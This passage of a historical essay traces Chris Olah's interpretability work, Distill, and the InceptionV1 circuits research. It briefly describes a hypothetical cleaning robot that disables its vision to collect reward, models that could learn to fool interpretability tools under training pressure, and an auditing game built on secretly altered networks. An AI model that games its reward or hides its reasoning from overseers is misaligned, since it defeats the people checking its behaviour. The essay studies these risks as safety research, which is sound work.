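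Data visualization shaped *Building Blocks* even more. *Building Blocks* criticized machine learning researchers for developing methods without good interfaces, and interface researchers for not engaging deeply with the methods. Arvind Satyanarayan created most of the final interfaces, and MIT's visualization group lists the article among its publications. The article cites a 1986 paper on automatic chart design that contains precedents for its grammar for combining displays and its rule that a display shouldn't lead viewers to false conclusions. The ideas about networks were older than the collaboration, since Mordvintsev had built the first demonstrations in 2015. The atlases also drew on both fields. Andrej Karpathy had arranged photographs by their activations in 2014, and the atlases' grid of averages works like a histogram.

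These groups knew each other's work. Justin Gilmer, a co-author of both the concept vectors and sanity checks papers, was acting editor for *Building Blocks*. Qiqi Yan, one of the three inventors of integrated gradients, reviewed it. David Bau reviewed the atlases paper, and Phillip Isola, a vision researcher, was its editor. Vision researchers, like safety researchers, looked beyond heatmaps to hidden layers.

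Their stated reasons were mostly practical. Adebayo and colleagues mention regulation, debugging and bias, and Kim's team wanted models to reflect "our values", with gender and race as examples. OpenAI, where Olah worked by 2019, promoted the atlases as a way to find spurious correlations, according to Packt, a technology publisher. Only *Building Blocks* also names aligned AI as a goal. Critics of saliency maps also received money from people concerned about advanced AI. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo acknowledged a fellowship from Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research.

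## The people, money and reasons behind the work at Google Brain and OpenAI, 2015 to 2020

Chris Olah worked on most of the articles that Google and OpenAI researchers published about feature visualization, from *Inceptionism* to the activation atlases. He was also joint first author of a well-known early paper on AI safety. If worries about advanced AI shaped this research, they probably did so largely through him. Some of the evidence about his reasons dates from the time. The rest comes from two long interviews with him in 2021, after he had left OpenAI to help start the safety-focused company Anthropic, so it is weaker evidence of what he thought in 2015.

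### How Olah came to study neural networks

Olah has no university degree. In the 2021 80,000 Hours interview *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, he recalled dropping out to support an acquaintance through a trial that ended in acquittal. In 2012 he won a Thiel Fellowship, a $100,000 award for young people to pursue their own projects, and spent about a year working on 3D printers before his main collaborator quit. Michael Nielsen, whom Olah knew in Toronto, was running a seminar to prepare a textbook on neural networks, and Olah switched to machine learning.

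Olah already knew people who would become important in AI safety. He was friends with Dario Amodei, then a graduate student who gave a large part of his stipend to the charity evaluator GiveWell. Through Amodei he met Holden Karnofsky, of GiveWell and Open Philanthropy. As Olah remembered it, Karnofsky told him that his 3D-printing plans weren't valuable, though they were a good way to build skills, and did not suggest machine learning. Olah had become excited about machine learning separately, because neural networks could do things that nobody knew how to program, and nobody knew how they did them. He traced this curiosity back to when he was 19. In 2021 he also gave safety as a reason for caring about how the networks worked, but he didn't say when that reason had become important to him.

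Jeff Dean of Google Brain, Google's deep learning group, offered Olah an internship, which lasted two years. The group had about 30 people, and he remembered that very few of them thought about what went on inside networks. After hearing Mordvintsev talk about the first DeepDream results, he dropped his other projects to join the work. He also tried to talk to colleagues about effective altruism, but thought he had only confused them. The movement is devoted to doing as much good as possible, and many of its members regard advanced AI as a major danger.

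Even the simple facts in these recollections are uncertain, and the motives are harder to check than the dates. The interviewer dated the founding of Olah's journal, Distill, to 2018, a year too late, and said Olah had spent four years at Google, while Olah thought it was five or six.

### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

By June 2016 Olah was writing about safety himself. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) discussed accidents, defined as unintended and harmful behavior that results from poor design. Three of the six authors worked at Google Brain, and the others were at Stanford, Berkeley and OpenAI.

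"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses an imaginary office-cleaning robot to illustrate five problems. The robot might knock over a vase to cross the room faster. If it earns reward whenever it sees no mess, it might switch off its vision. Its owners can't inspect every job closely, so it has to learn from easily collected but imperfect signals of whether they are satisfied. While experimenting, it might put a wet mop into an electrical outlet. And a strategy it learned in an office might be dangerous in a factory.

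The paper was clearly motivated by safety, but it argued that scenarios about superintelligent machines were unnecessary for discussing accidents and could make the discussion too speculative.

Interpretability hardly appears in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. It is not one of the five problems, and none of the proposed experiments involves examining a network's hidden layers. Near the end, the paper lists six related topics, including privacy, fairness, security and "transparency". Transparency gets a single question, about how people can understand what complicated systems are doing. The four references for that question are *Inceptionism*, a separate 2015 blog post by Olah, and the papers by Yosinski's and Nguyen's teams on producing clearer pictures of what units respond to.

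A year after DeepDream, Olah was worried enough about AI safety to help lead a paper on it, but the paper treated his main research topic as a neighboring subject. He and his co-authors wanted problems that were ready for experiments, and in 2016 nobody had a good way to measure whether a picture of a channel made a system safer. Olah may already have seen a closer connection than his co-authors did, but the paper is good evidence only that he cared about safety by 2016, not that he studied networks for that reason.

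In the paper, Amodei and colleagues also drew on vision research, citing the 2013 discovery of adversarial examples as a reason to distrust rewards computed by neural networks. If an agent is rewarded whenever a network classifies a room as clean, it could look for inputs that cause a misclassification instead of cleaning the room.

The people named in the acknowledgments include Karnofsky, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, and Daniel Dewey, who later handled a grant connected with Olah's journal. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, supported Paul Christiano's work on the paper. The acknowledgments also thank Google Brain for encouraging publication.

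### Distill and its prize

On March 20, 2017, Olah and Shan Carter, a software engineer at Google Brain, launched Distill, the online journal that later published *Feature Visualization*, *Building Blocks* and *Zoom In*. In an announcement published in the journal, Carter and Olah (2017) wrote that science is about human understanding as well as new results. They complained that researchers who produced excellent explanations or interactive diagrams got no academic credit, because no machine learning journal or conference was dedicated to such work. They planned to offer a journal, prizes and software for making interactive articles. According to Distill's guide for authors, the journal would take new research, explanations of existing work and occasional essays.

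Several organizations announced their support for the journal Distill. Y Combinator's announcement, *Distill*, named Olah and Carter as founding editors and the key people behind the project. Brockman and Karpathy (2017), in *Distill*, said that Karpathy would represent OpenAI on the steering committee and that Brockman was helping to fund the prize. In its own announcement, also titled *Distill*, DeepMind reported that Shakir Mohamed had joined the same committee and argued that clear communication lets researchers build on each other's findings. The announcements from Google, OpenAI and DeepMind do not mention any danger from AI.

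The prize had a fund of $125,000. Distill's page on the prize lists the donors as Olah, Brockman, Dean, DeepMind and Open Philanthropy, and says awards were expected to be $10,000 each, so the fund could cover twelve. The prize was legally separate from the journal, and the judges could reward a clear explanation of any machine learning topic, wherever it had appeared, so the fund was not specifically for interpretability research.

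Open Philanthropy gave $25,000, a fifth of the total. Its *Distill Prize for Clarity in Machine Learning* lists the grant under potential risks from advanced AI and explains the reasons for it. Open Philanthropy hoped to foster a culture in which researchers fully understood how their systems worked, because it expected this to make undesirable side effects less likely. It also wanted to get to know researchers who wrote clearly about machine learning, since they might be more willing to think clearly about AI risk. Clear explanations might also make machine learning more interpretable over time, which could reduce the risks, but this was "not a major consideration".

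Open Philanthropy also estimated a 90% chance that the prize would go ahead without its money, made up of a 60% chance that someone would run it equally well and a 30% chance that it would be of lower quality. It expected its help in administering the prize to be significant too. The grant shows that a major safety funder took an interest in this group in early 2017, but it hardly shows that safety money built the group. Most of the fund came from the other four donors, who included Olah and employees of two AI companies.

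Distill stayed small. In an editorial update (Distill, 2018), the editors said they were content to run a "bespoke" journal that made unusual kinds of research respectable. They acknowledged that many people in Distill's small community knew each other socially, so they often had to bring in independent editors to avoid conflicts of interest. Olah said in 2021 that some outsiders had still thought it corrupt for the editors to publish in their own journal.

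On July 2, 2021, the editors announced a one-year hiatus. *Distill Hiatus* (2021) explained that the journal's volunteers were struggling with burnout, and that the editors were no longer sure a journal was better than encouraging authors to publish on their own. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Olah said that much of the original reasoning had been wrong. He explained that a good tutorial might take five times as much work as an ordinary paper, so equal academic credit would not persuade many people to write one, and those who did were mostly motivated by passion. He added that few institutions cared whether such work appeared in a journal, because flexible ones judged it on its merits and traditional ones found Distill too strange.

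### Rewarding a network for its reasons

*Building Blocks*, published in March 2018, made the connection that *Concrete Problems* had not. Near the end, Olah and Satyanarayan considered how people could use interpretability to change networks as well as study them.

Many goals are too subtle to write down as a formula, so researchers had begun to train systems on human judgments of their behavior. But a person who sees only the behavior can miss problems such as discrimination spread thinly through a system's decisions, or a way of deciding that causes harm only in situations that never come up in training. Olah and Satyanarayan proposed that people should also judge how the system reached its decisions, so that training could produce systems that make the right decisions for the right reasons.

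This was technically plausible because most of their methods are differentiable, meaning that a computer can calculate how each weight affects the result. A training program could therefore include an explanation in the quantity it tries to reduce. One simple version would be

total loss = error on the labels + λ × (attribution of an unwanted channel)²

Suppose a network recognizes dumbbells partly from the arms that lift them. If the arm channel contributes 2 to the "dumbbell" score and λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.4. Training can reduce the penalty by weakening the connection between arms and dumbbells, as the researcher wants, or by moving the information about arms into channels that the formula doesn't cover. In the second case, the explanation would look better, but the network would still use the arms.

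Olah and Satyanarayan warned that a model trained to look right in their interface might mislead them, and wrote that training models this way puts interpretability methods in an "adversarial setting". They closed the article with the hope that interpretability would help people oversee AI and build "fair, safe, and aligned AI systems."

These passages are a small part of a long article, which opens with other reasons for explaining networks, including detecting bias and scientific curiosity. But they are much better evidence than a passing reference to safety would be, because they describe a specific problem, a way to address it and how that approach could fail. The authors also thanked six people for conversations about how interpretability relates to safety, including Amodei and Christiano, who had co-written *Concrete Problems*, and Dewey, who had investigated the Distill grant. Olah's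 interpretability research and his contacts in AI safety were connected by March 2018 at the latest.

### The Clarity team at OpenAI

Olah was still at Google Brain when *Building Blocks* came out. He then moved to OpenAI and founded the Clarity team. In 2021 he told 80,000 Hours that he had developed a strong and "very idiosyncratic" vision of interpretability research, and that he wanted to build a group around it and share results publicly while the work was in progress. His manager and Dean supported him, and all three agreed that Google probably wasn't the best place for it.

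None of these reasons concerns safety. Safety may still have played a part, since he was answering an interviewer's question about his career. But the move alone doesn't show that he had left an ordinary research laboratory for a safety project. The best evidence of the team's purpose comes from late 2019.

### Hubinger's account of Olah's views

On November 1, 2019, Evan Hubinger published *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* on the Alignment Forum. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system that could do most intellectual work as well as people can. Hubinger wrote the post after long exchanges with Olah and warned that it was his own interpretation. Olah replied that it was a fairly accurate description of his "present views". The post is therefore the fullest statement from these years of why Olah thought interpretability could make AI safer, although it doesn't show how long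 he had held these views.

Olah gave Hubinger four ways in which interpretability might help, in order of importance, and the first was auditing. Before releasing a system, its developers could inspect what it had learned and start again if they found something dangerous. Hubinger compared this to a mulligan, a second attempt at a bad golf shot. Auditing would work only if the system was not actively deceiving the tools. Developers could also audit each system as they built more capable ones, instead of waiting until the last moment.

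Better auditing was one of the Clarity team's main research goals, and the team measured its progress with a game. One researcher secretly alters a network, for example so that it labels any photograph containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another researcher then tries to work out what changed. The second player may use interpretability tools but may not look at the network's mistakes, because a few photographs of dogs and cats together would reveal the change. The rule matters because a dangerous system might make its worst mistake only in a situation that nobody has tested. Hubinger's post describes the game but gives no results, so it doesn't show how well the team did.

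Olah also hoped that researchers would design networks deliberately instead of trying many changes and keeping those that raised a test score. If they understood why a network worked, they would have a better idea of how it might fail. He expected that if partial understanding of networks became normal, the parts that nobody understood would stand out. Similarly, people who had only seen bridges made by piling up wood might not know what to worry about in a bigger bridge, but once they had seen an engineer calculate the loads, a bridge without calculations would alarm them.

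The third use was giving a model feedback on its reasons, an idea from *Building Blocks* that Olah compared to asking students to show their work. The Clarity team was also developing "model diffing", a way to compare two networks by the concepts they use. Hubinger thought an overseer could use it to follow how a network changed during training.

### Microscope AI

The last and most speculative use, microscope AI, was an alternative to building AI systems that act in the world. Developers could train a network only to make predictions, examine its internals to see what it had learned, and then make the decisions themselves. For example, instead of giving users translations as Google Translate does, a microscope AI would show them what the translation network had learned about languages.

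This idea has an older source in the 2015 blog post that *Concrete Problems* cites. In it, Olah compared pictures of a network's representations to the view through a telescope. An astronomer learns a little about the telescope and much more about the stars, and Olah thought researchers could likewise use networks to learn about the data. Hubinger quotes the passage as an early version of microscope AI. The post was about how people could see and understand data, not about safety, so curiosity about what networks know seems to have come before the safety proposal.

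Olah did not expect microscopes to compete well with systems that act for themselves, and he was mostly relying on the other three uses. But he objected that people in AI safety had accepted too readily that someone had to build such agents. Hubinger added that developers with a large lead might be able to use microscopes for some time while they worked out how to make agents safe.

Daniel Filan, who later reviewed the post on the forum, suggested Go as a test. Players had learned a great deal from the moves of Go programs stronger than any human, but as far as he knew, nobody had yet learned anything new about the game by looking inside one. He wasn't sure whether this was because the idea didn't work or because few people had tried it.

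### How interpretability might change with capability

All these uses depend on people being able to understand very capable networks. Olah was more optimistic about this than most people in AI safety. He thought researchers willing to study every neuron could in effect translate a whole network into readable code. The code might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a large operating system, but it would be faithful to the network.

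He drew a curve to show how he expected interpretability to change as networks became more capable:

- **Very simple models** are easy to understand. In linear regression, for instance, each input has one number that gives its effect.
- **Somewhat stronger models** are confusing, because they don't have the capacity to represent the concepts they need and rely on muddled substitutes.
- **Models approaching human ability** become clearer again as their concepts get closer to those people use.
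- **Models beyond human ability** become harder to understand, because their concepts are still crisp but increasingly alien.

Olah's evidence for the rise in the middle of the curve was that InceptionV1 was easier to interpret than the older and weaker AlexNet. The MIT group's count of concept detectors gives some independent support, since the newer networks it covered generally had more. But all these networks were image classifiers, and none had anything like general intelligence, so the rest of the curve was a guess. Filan pointed out that a network could use human concepts in a form that people would find very hard to recover. Brains are an example, since people share each other's concepts but neuroscientists can't identify them from the wiring.

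Hubinger was more hopeful about the far end of the curve. He thought interpretability might fall there only because the curve assumed an unaided human observer, and that people with AI assistance might keep up. Olah said the Go program AlphaGo Zero probably used ideas human players didn't have, but he hoped people could learn them with enough effort.

### The worry about speeding up AI

Understanding networks could also help people build more powerful ones, which someone worried about advanced AI might not want. According to Hubinger, Olah accepted this drawback and thought the benefits would outweigh it. He argued that if design based on understanding outperformed automated searches for better networks, AI would advance faster, but its builders would also understand what they were building. If it didn't, he thought interpretability would speed up AI progress very little, and people could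 still use it for auditing.

A forum member called Raemon objected that partial understanding might be enough to make AI much more powerful without being enough to make it safe. Hubinger answered that evolution had produced general intelligence without any understanding, so developers could probably do the same, and another route to general intelligence that was easier to make safe would still be an improvement. This reply is reasonable if someone is going to build such systems anyway, but less convincing if partial understanding brings them much sooner.

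Olah himself replied, more practically, that interpretability was so far behind ordinary trial and error that it would help with safety well before it sped up AI. As an example, he said that studying InceptionV1 for a long time had suggested to his team that it might help to add neurons to a cluster that detects three-dimensional curvature. Meanwhile, other researchers had added layers and tried a dozen other changes without any such study, and had got much better results. He said he would be more cautious if he thought interpretability was already speeding up AI.

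He also reported that when he asked machine learning researchers at leading groups in 2018 what would make them care about interpretability, nearly all of them wanted it to show them how to improve their models. He concluded that the field would grow much faster once it could do that, which was also when it would begin to make AI more capable. Mainstream researchers and safety researchers could want the same tools, but safety researchers worried about the gains in capability that would attract mainstream researchers.

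### Changing what researchers value

According to Hubinger, Olah wanted to change machine learning as a whole. He hoped much of the field would study what networks do instead of competing for the best score on standard tests. Interpretability could attract researchers who couldn't afford to train the largest networks, and there were still many easy discoveries to make. He also wanted to recruit neuroscientists and systems biologists, who were used to working out the parts and connections of complicated systems.

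In this account, Distill was part of the plan. It would let researchers build careers on the kind of work Olah wanted more of by giving them academic credit for it. This fits the purpose Carter and Olah announced in 2017, but it adds a connection to safety that isn't in their launch announcement. Olah may have had that connection in mind from the start and left it out of a post for a general audience, or he may have made it later. Open Philanthropy's hope for a culture of understanding shows that at least one donor had made a similar connection by March 2017.

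### Curiosity alongside safety

In the same discussion, Olah wrote that he was "probably more motivated by aesthetics than optimism." He had been obsessed with what goes on inside neural networks for almost seven years, and found the partial answers beautiful. His readers cared a great deal about AI safety, which gave him a reason to emphasize safety as his motive, so the admission is more credible than it would have been in a machine learning journal. He also described years of false starts, including work on very small networks, which suggests that he would have kept going even without quick results for safety.

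He gave a similar mixture of reasons in the other 2021 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*. By then his safety argument was that developers can test only for the problems they think of, and that looking inside a system might reveal the rest. A system might also behave well for bad reasons, such as seeking a reward rather than trying to help. But he said he wasn't confident about what the safety problem was and had often been wrong about it. He also valued understanding even where safety didn't require it, and said he found it sad to imagine a future in which AI is safe but people no longer understand the world they live in.

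### Collaborators with other reasons

Hubinger's post brought Olah attention, but he objected in a comment that, to the extent his ideas seemed new to people in AI safety, the credit belonged to a separate community "loosely clustered around Distill". He added that he spoke only for himself and that not everyone in that community would agree with him, especially about safety.

His collaborators' statements and actions support this. Mordvintsev made the first DeepDream pictures out of curiosity. Olah's interest in safety can't explain them, because Olah joined only after seeing them.

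Shan Carter said at Distill's launch that he wanted to help people understand research through better explanations and interactive diagrams. Olah credited Carter and Nielsen, who had written a Distill article about using AI to extend human intelligence, with deeply influencing the idea of microscope AI. An interest in giving people better tools for thinking had helped produce an idea that Olah could present as a safety proposal.

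Arvind Satyanarayan's motives are harder to judge. He and Olah wrote the text of *Building Blocks* together, including its hopes for safe and aligned AI, but the article's notes on contributions don't show which of them wrote those passages. The notes list his work on the interfaces and, with Olah, on relating the article to research on human-computer interaction. He was evidently willing to put his name to a safety argument, but that doesn't show that safety was his reason for taking part.

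Nick Cammarata worked on the Clarity team and, according to Olah, coined the term "microscope AI". This shows he took part in the team's discussions of how people might use advanced AI, but it is weak evidence of why he studied image networks.

In the forum discussion, Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI safety, asked what it could mean for readable code to be faithful to a neural network. Gabriel Goh, another member of the team, answered that they wanted an interpretable network that could replace the original without any loss of accuracy, and were not interested in approximations. He gave no safety reason for this strict standard. When Dai suggested starting with a toy network of perhaps 100 neurons, Goh replied that the team was already working through "a fairly sophisticated vision model."

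## The circuits work on an image model, 2020 to 2021

The vision model that Goh mentioned was InceptionV1. The Clarity team published *Zoom In*, its first full account of the work, on March 10, 2020. The article opened the Circuits thread, a series of short Distill articles that each examine a small part of a network. Later that year, in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a talk for vision researchers at the CVPR conference, Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well (these articles use "neuron" to mean a channel). In the early layers, it had covered about 80%. He added that nobody yet understood any non-trivial network completely, and challenged the audience to do so for just one.

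### From pictures of channels to the weights between them

Feature visualization had given the team a picture for every channel. To explain how a channel detects a dog's head, they also had to read the weights that connect it to the previous layer.

Olah described a plan with two difficult steps, understanding the channels and then understanding the weights between them. If the network is compared to a computer program, the pictures are like variable names, since a picture of a dog's head is easier to remember and more informative than "4b:409".

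Working between neighboring layers also avoids most of the difficulties with attribution, as *Building Blocks* had argued. Before the ReLU, each input's contribution is its activation times its weight.

Many channels in InceptionV1 get their input through a bottleneck, a small set of channels that first compresses the previous layer. Olah and colleagues multiplied the weights into and out of the bottleneck and displayed the product, which ignores the ReLU in between. Suppose an early channel feeds two bottleneck channels with weights 1 and −1, and these feed a later channel with weights 2 and −2. The product is 1 × 2 + (−1) × (−2) = 4. But when the early channel is at 1, the ReLU sets the second bottleneck channel to 0, and the later channel receives only 2. The displayed weights are a good guide to whether one channel excites or inhibits another, but they aren't exact.

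In 2018, Olah began trying to explain channels by their weights. Goh then explained several more channels and found the first pattern that recurred across circuits. Cammarata extended the work to larger and deeper circuits and studied the curve detectors in detail.

### Three claims

The essay makes three claims about neural networks:

- Features are the basic units of a network. They correspond to directions in a layer's activations, and people can rigorously study and understand them.
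- Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also study and understand.
- Similar features and circuits form in different networks and for different tasks.

Olah and colleagues called the claims speculative and stated them strongly on purpose. They were following the example of the biologist Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839. Biologists still accept the first two, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong.

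Researchers disagreed most openly about the first claim. Some thought it almost trivial that networks contain meaningful neurons. Others suspected that earlier researchers had misread the neurons they described, or that image networks respond mainly to texture and local detail, as Nguyen's team had argued in 2014. The claim is also hard to refute because it covers any direction in a layer, so finding a meaningless channel shows only that this channel is not a feature. The circuits team responded by documenting a few chosen cases so thoroughly that a skeptic would have to say exactly what was missing.

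### Ten channels that detect curves

Their main case was a family of ten curve detectors in mixed3b, a fairly early layer. Each responds to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels at its own preferred angle. Curves were a good choice because nearly everyone accepted that networks contain edge detectors, while many doubted that they contain detectors for ears or cars, and curves lie in between. Olah and colleagues offered seven kinds of evidence:

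| Evidence | What the team did | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualization | Searched for images that excite a channel | The images show curves |
| Dataset examples | Collected ImageNet images at different levels of activation | Clear curves at the right angle excite it strongly, poorer ones moderately |
| Synthetic examples | Drew curves with varied angles, curvatures and backgrounds | It responds only near its preferred angle, and not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners |
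| Joint tuning | Rotated images that excite one channel | As its activation falls, the next channel's rises |
| Incoming weights | Read how earlier channels feed it | The weights describe a way to detect curves |
| Outgoing weights | Looked at which later channels use it | They detect circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature |
| Hand-written circuit | Set all the weights by hand | The copy behaves much like the original |

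Later in 2020, *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues) examined the family more closely, using channel 379 for the most laborious tests. The channel is active in only 11% of cases across the dataset. Without seeing the activations, Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, curves more than 45 degrees off the channel's preferred orientation, and images with no curve. The sample included a fixed number of images from each band of activation so that the rare strong responses would be represented. The groups separated well, but the channel also responded to many images that Cammarata hadn't labeled as curves.

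Counting images gives a poor idea of what channel 379 does, because weak activations are far more common than strong ones. The team therefore weighted each image by its activation. If a channel outputs 10 for each of ninety images and 500 for each of ten others, those ten supply 5,000 of the total output of 5,900, or about 85%. Measured this way, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of channel 379's output.

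That leaves 45%, which the team attributed to labeling errors and to noisy images that activated the channel. After labeling hundreds of images, Cammarata began to see afterimages and could no longer tell faint curves from illusions. When the team made pictures of the inputs that had excited the channel, they found subtle curves that the labeling had missed, and suggested that the channel was better than a person at this task. They may well be right, but they settled disagreements between the channel and the labeler in the channel's favor, and the only labeler was one of the authors.

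Drawn curves avoid this problem, because whoever draws a curve knows its angle and radius. Some of the drawings raised the channel's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset. Color and filling made little difference. The team also drew sharp angles and rounded them step by step into arcs. The peak activation rose at each step, so the channel was responding to curvature as well as orientation. But barely visible changes to a drawing could move the activation by several standard deviations, which the team saw as a small-scale version of the adversarial problem.

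The ten channels also respond less to curves at certain angles, and some other channels, each responding to curves at two different angles, help fill these gaps. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the same layers and found more curve features. According to *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), both the neurons and the autoencoder features split up a single, continuous representation of a curve's angle. If so, the 2020 team was right that the network represents curves but divided the representation into arbitrary pieces.

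The team had expected to understand the curve detector family in a week but spent months on it, an alarming pace for anyone who hopes to reverse engineer a whole network. They replied in *Curve Detectors* that a few seconds with a channel's feature visualization and dataset examples usually reveal its main function, as they had for the curve detectors, and that the remaining months went into detail. That answer is reasonable for cataloging channels, but it is less reassuring for auditing a network for rare and dangerous behavior, because such behavior would be in the detail.

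### The weights that build a curve detector

The curve detectors in mixed3b get most of their input from line detectors and simpler curve detectors in the previous layer. When an early and a later curve detector prefer the same angle, the positive weights in the 5×5 grid that links them trace the shape of the curve. The early detector excites the later one wherever it responds to a piece of curve along that path. Weights from early detectors for the opposite angle are negative along the same path.

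A simplified version might have three points along the arc, each with a weight of +1 for the matching early detector and −1 for the opposing one. If a curve produces an activation of 2 in the matching detector at each point, the sum is 6. A curve bending the other way activates the opposing detector instead and gives −6, which the ReLU turns into 0.

In the real network, the pattern of weights rotates along with the preferred angle of the later channel. The team called circuits with this symmetry "equivariant." Because of the symmetry, someone who understands how one of the ten detectors works largely understands the other nine.

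To test the team's explanation, Olah wrote a small Python program that used it to fill in the weights of an empty network. The program set up hundreds of channels over five layers, ending in curve detectors. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, January 2021) presents an expanded version. The hand-written network combines edge filters into lines, lines into small curves, and both into full curve detectors. Its detectors approximated InceptionV1's on drawn curves across a range of radii and angles.

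This is an impressive result for a circuit with around 50,000 parameters. The working copy proves that the team's algorithm can detect curves, but not that InceptionV1 uses the same algorithm. For that, the team relied on the trained weights, where they had found the same pattern. The copy also handled colors and textures less well than the original. The team had evidently worked out how the network detects curves, but less completely how it detects them in real photographs. They were still far from meeting Goh's standard of a readable network that could replace the original without losing accuracy.

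### Dog heads facing left and right

The second circuit covers four layers and explains how InceptionV1 recognizes a dog's head whichever way it faces. For three layers the network has two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right, and each inhibits the other. Channels at the end take input from both pathways and respond to heads facing either way.

If L and R are the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head, a minimal version would be

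left = max(0, L − R)
right = max(0, R − L)
either = left + right

With L = 5 and R = 1, the left pathway is at 4, the right one at 0, and the last channel at 4. Swapping L and R still leaves the last channel at 4. If both are 5, the pathways cancel and the last channel is at 0. This resembles XOR, a logical operation that is true when exactly one of two statements is true. Olah and colleagues wrote that the real circuit has some XOR-like properties.

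The weights also depend on position. One pair of channels detects a head and neck together, and the head excites each channel only if it is on the correct side of the neck. In the final step, left-facing and right-facing heads excite the combined channel over regions that extend in different directions from the center, so that the snout is at the same point for both.

The circuit surprised the team because training could have produced something much cruder, such as a channel that responded to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout, which would also recognize heads facing both ways. The separate pathways are evidence against the view that image networks respond only to texture. But they don't fully explain how the later detectors recognize heads, since other connections carry information about parts of heads to those detectors more directly.

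In the CVPR talk, Olah reported that when the team removed this circuit's channel for right-facing heads with necks, the network misclassified animals that faced right. The wiring predicts this specific error, so the experiment is better evidence than another picture would be. It shows that the channel matters for classifying right-facing animals, but it doesn't show that the two pathways inhibit each other as the team described.

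### Windows above, wheels below

The third circuit ends in a car detector, which Olah and colleagues identify as channel 447 of the layer mixed4c. It receives input from channels in mixed4b, including a window detector and a wheel detector. Windows excite the car detector near the top of the area it covers, and wheels excite it near the bottom.

Invented numbers can show how such weights combine. Suppose the area has only an upper and a lower half, and

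car = max(0, windows above − 0.5 × windows below + wheels below − 0.5 × wheels above − 4)

| Image | Windows above | Windows below | Wheels above | Wheels below | Sum | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Car upside down | 0 | 3 | 4 | 0 | −7.5 | 0 |
| House | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | −2.5 | 0 |
| Bicycle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Neither the windows nor the wheels are enough on their own, so the unit behaves roughly like a logical AND, though a bicycle that excited the wheel detector at 6 would still give an activation of 2. Unlike a heatmap of one photograph of a car, the formula can also be used to predict how the unit will respond to images nobody has tried. For example, moving a car's wheels above its windows should switch the detector off.

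### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

The clean car detector in layer mixed4c sends its signal to several channels in the next layer, mixed4d, that mostly detect dogs, rather than to another clean car detector. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and suggested that it lets a network represent more features than it has neurons.

Suppose three channels, A, B and C, each detect a different dog feature, and a car also adds 3 to each of them. A car produces the activations (3, 3, 3), and the first dog feature at full strength produces (5, 0, 0). A later unit that computes max(0, A + B + C − 6) outputs 3 for the car and 0 for the dog. Another that computes max(0, A − B) outputs 5 for the dog and 0 for the car. Three channels can therefore represent four features if only one is present at a time. If the dog and the car appear together, the activations are (8, 3, 3), and the car unit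 outputs 8 instead of 3. The team therefore expected this to work as long as dogs and cars rarely appear in the same place.

A layer with n channels has only n directions at exact right angles to one another, but the number of directions nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n, which leaves plenty of room for such arrangements. In 2020 this point appeared in a footnote, and the mathematical theory came later.

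In the car circuit, the network had already separated cars from dogs, so the mixing in mixed4d can't be due to an inability to tell them apart, which would have been the simplest explanation for neurons that respond to both. But one circuit is little evidence for why the mixing occurs. The team believed that it saves neurons for more important tasks, but they had not yet tested this.

Olah and colleagues used superposition to explain polysemantic neurons, such as the unit that *Feature Visualization* had described in 2017 as responding to cats, foxes and cars. They now described the same channel as responding to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The two descriptions are similar, but their differences show how much the labels depended on which images people looked at. Some confusing channels are not polysemantic. Channel 406 of mixed4a looked like a curve detector with odd extra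 responses at two other angles, but *Curve Detectors* reports that dataset examples showed it detects the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle.

Polysemantic neurons are a serious obstacle to reading weights. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections that nobody can examine separately. The team hoped researchers could "unfold" a trained network into one with pure features, or train networks without polysemantic neurons, but it had no working method for either. Olah's plan for reverse engineering starts with understanding the neurons, so without such a method it could succeed only in the parts of a network where most neurons had one meaning.

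### The evidence for universality

The third claim had the least support, and Olah and colleagues described their evidence as anecdotal. They had seen curve detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a ResNet, including some networks trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. They had also seen high-low frequency detectors in all four. These detectors respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other, a pattern that often marks the edge of an object against a blurred background.

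High-low frequency detectors are useful examples because nobody on the team had expected them. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) contrasts them with curve detectors, which are natural for a vision system to have and which biologists had already found in animals. A researcher looking for curve detectors may find them by wishful thinking, which is less likely with a feature nobody had imagined.

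Both families come from early layers, however, where features are simple and networks have the least freedom to differ. The team had no comparable evidence for features that detect dog heads or cars. They also had not compared the weights, so the circuits might differ between networks even if the features were universal. They thought the kind of science that was possible depended on whether the universality claim was true. If it was, researchers could draw up something like a periodic table of visual features. If it was mostly false, they would have to study a few socially important models one at a time and hope that companies stopped replacing them every year.

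### Precedents in vision research and neuroscience

The team acknowledged that the first and third claims were not new. The closest precedent for universality was a 2015 study of "convergent learning" by Yixuan Li, Jason Yosinski, Jeff Clune and colleagues. They trained several networks of the same design from different random starting weights and looked for pairs of units whose activations rose and fell together. Only some features appeared in every network. Olah and colleagues found this suggestive but objected that two units can correlate highly without detecting the same thing. For example, a detector for fur texture and a detector for dogs' bodies would often be active in the same photographs. Olah's team wanted researchers to identify a feature first, using tests like those for curves, and then look for it in other networks.

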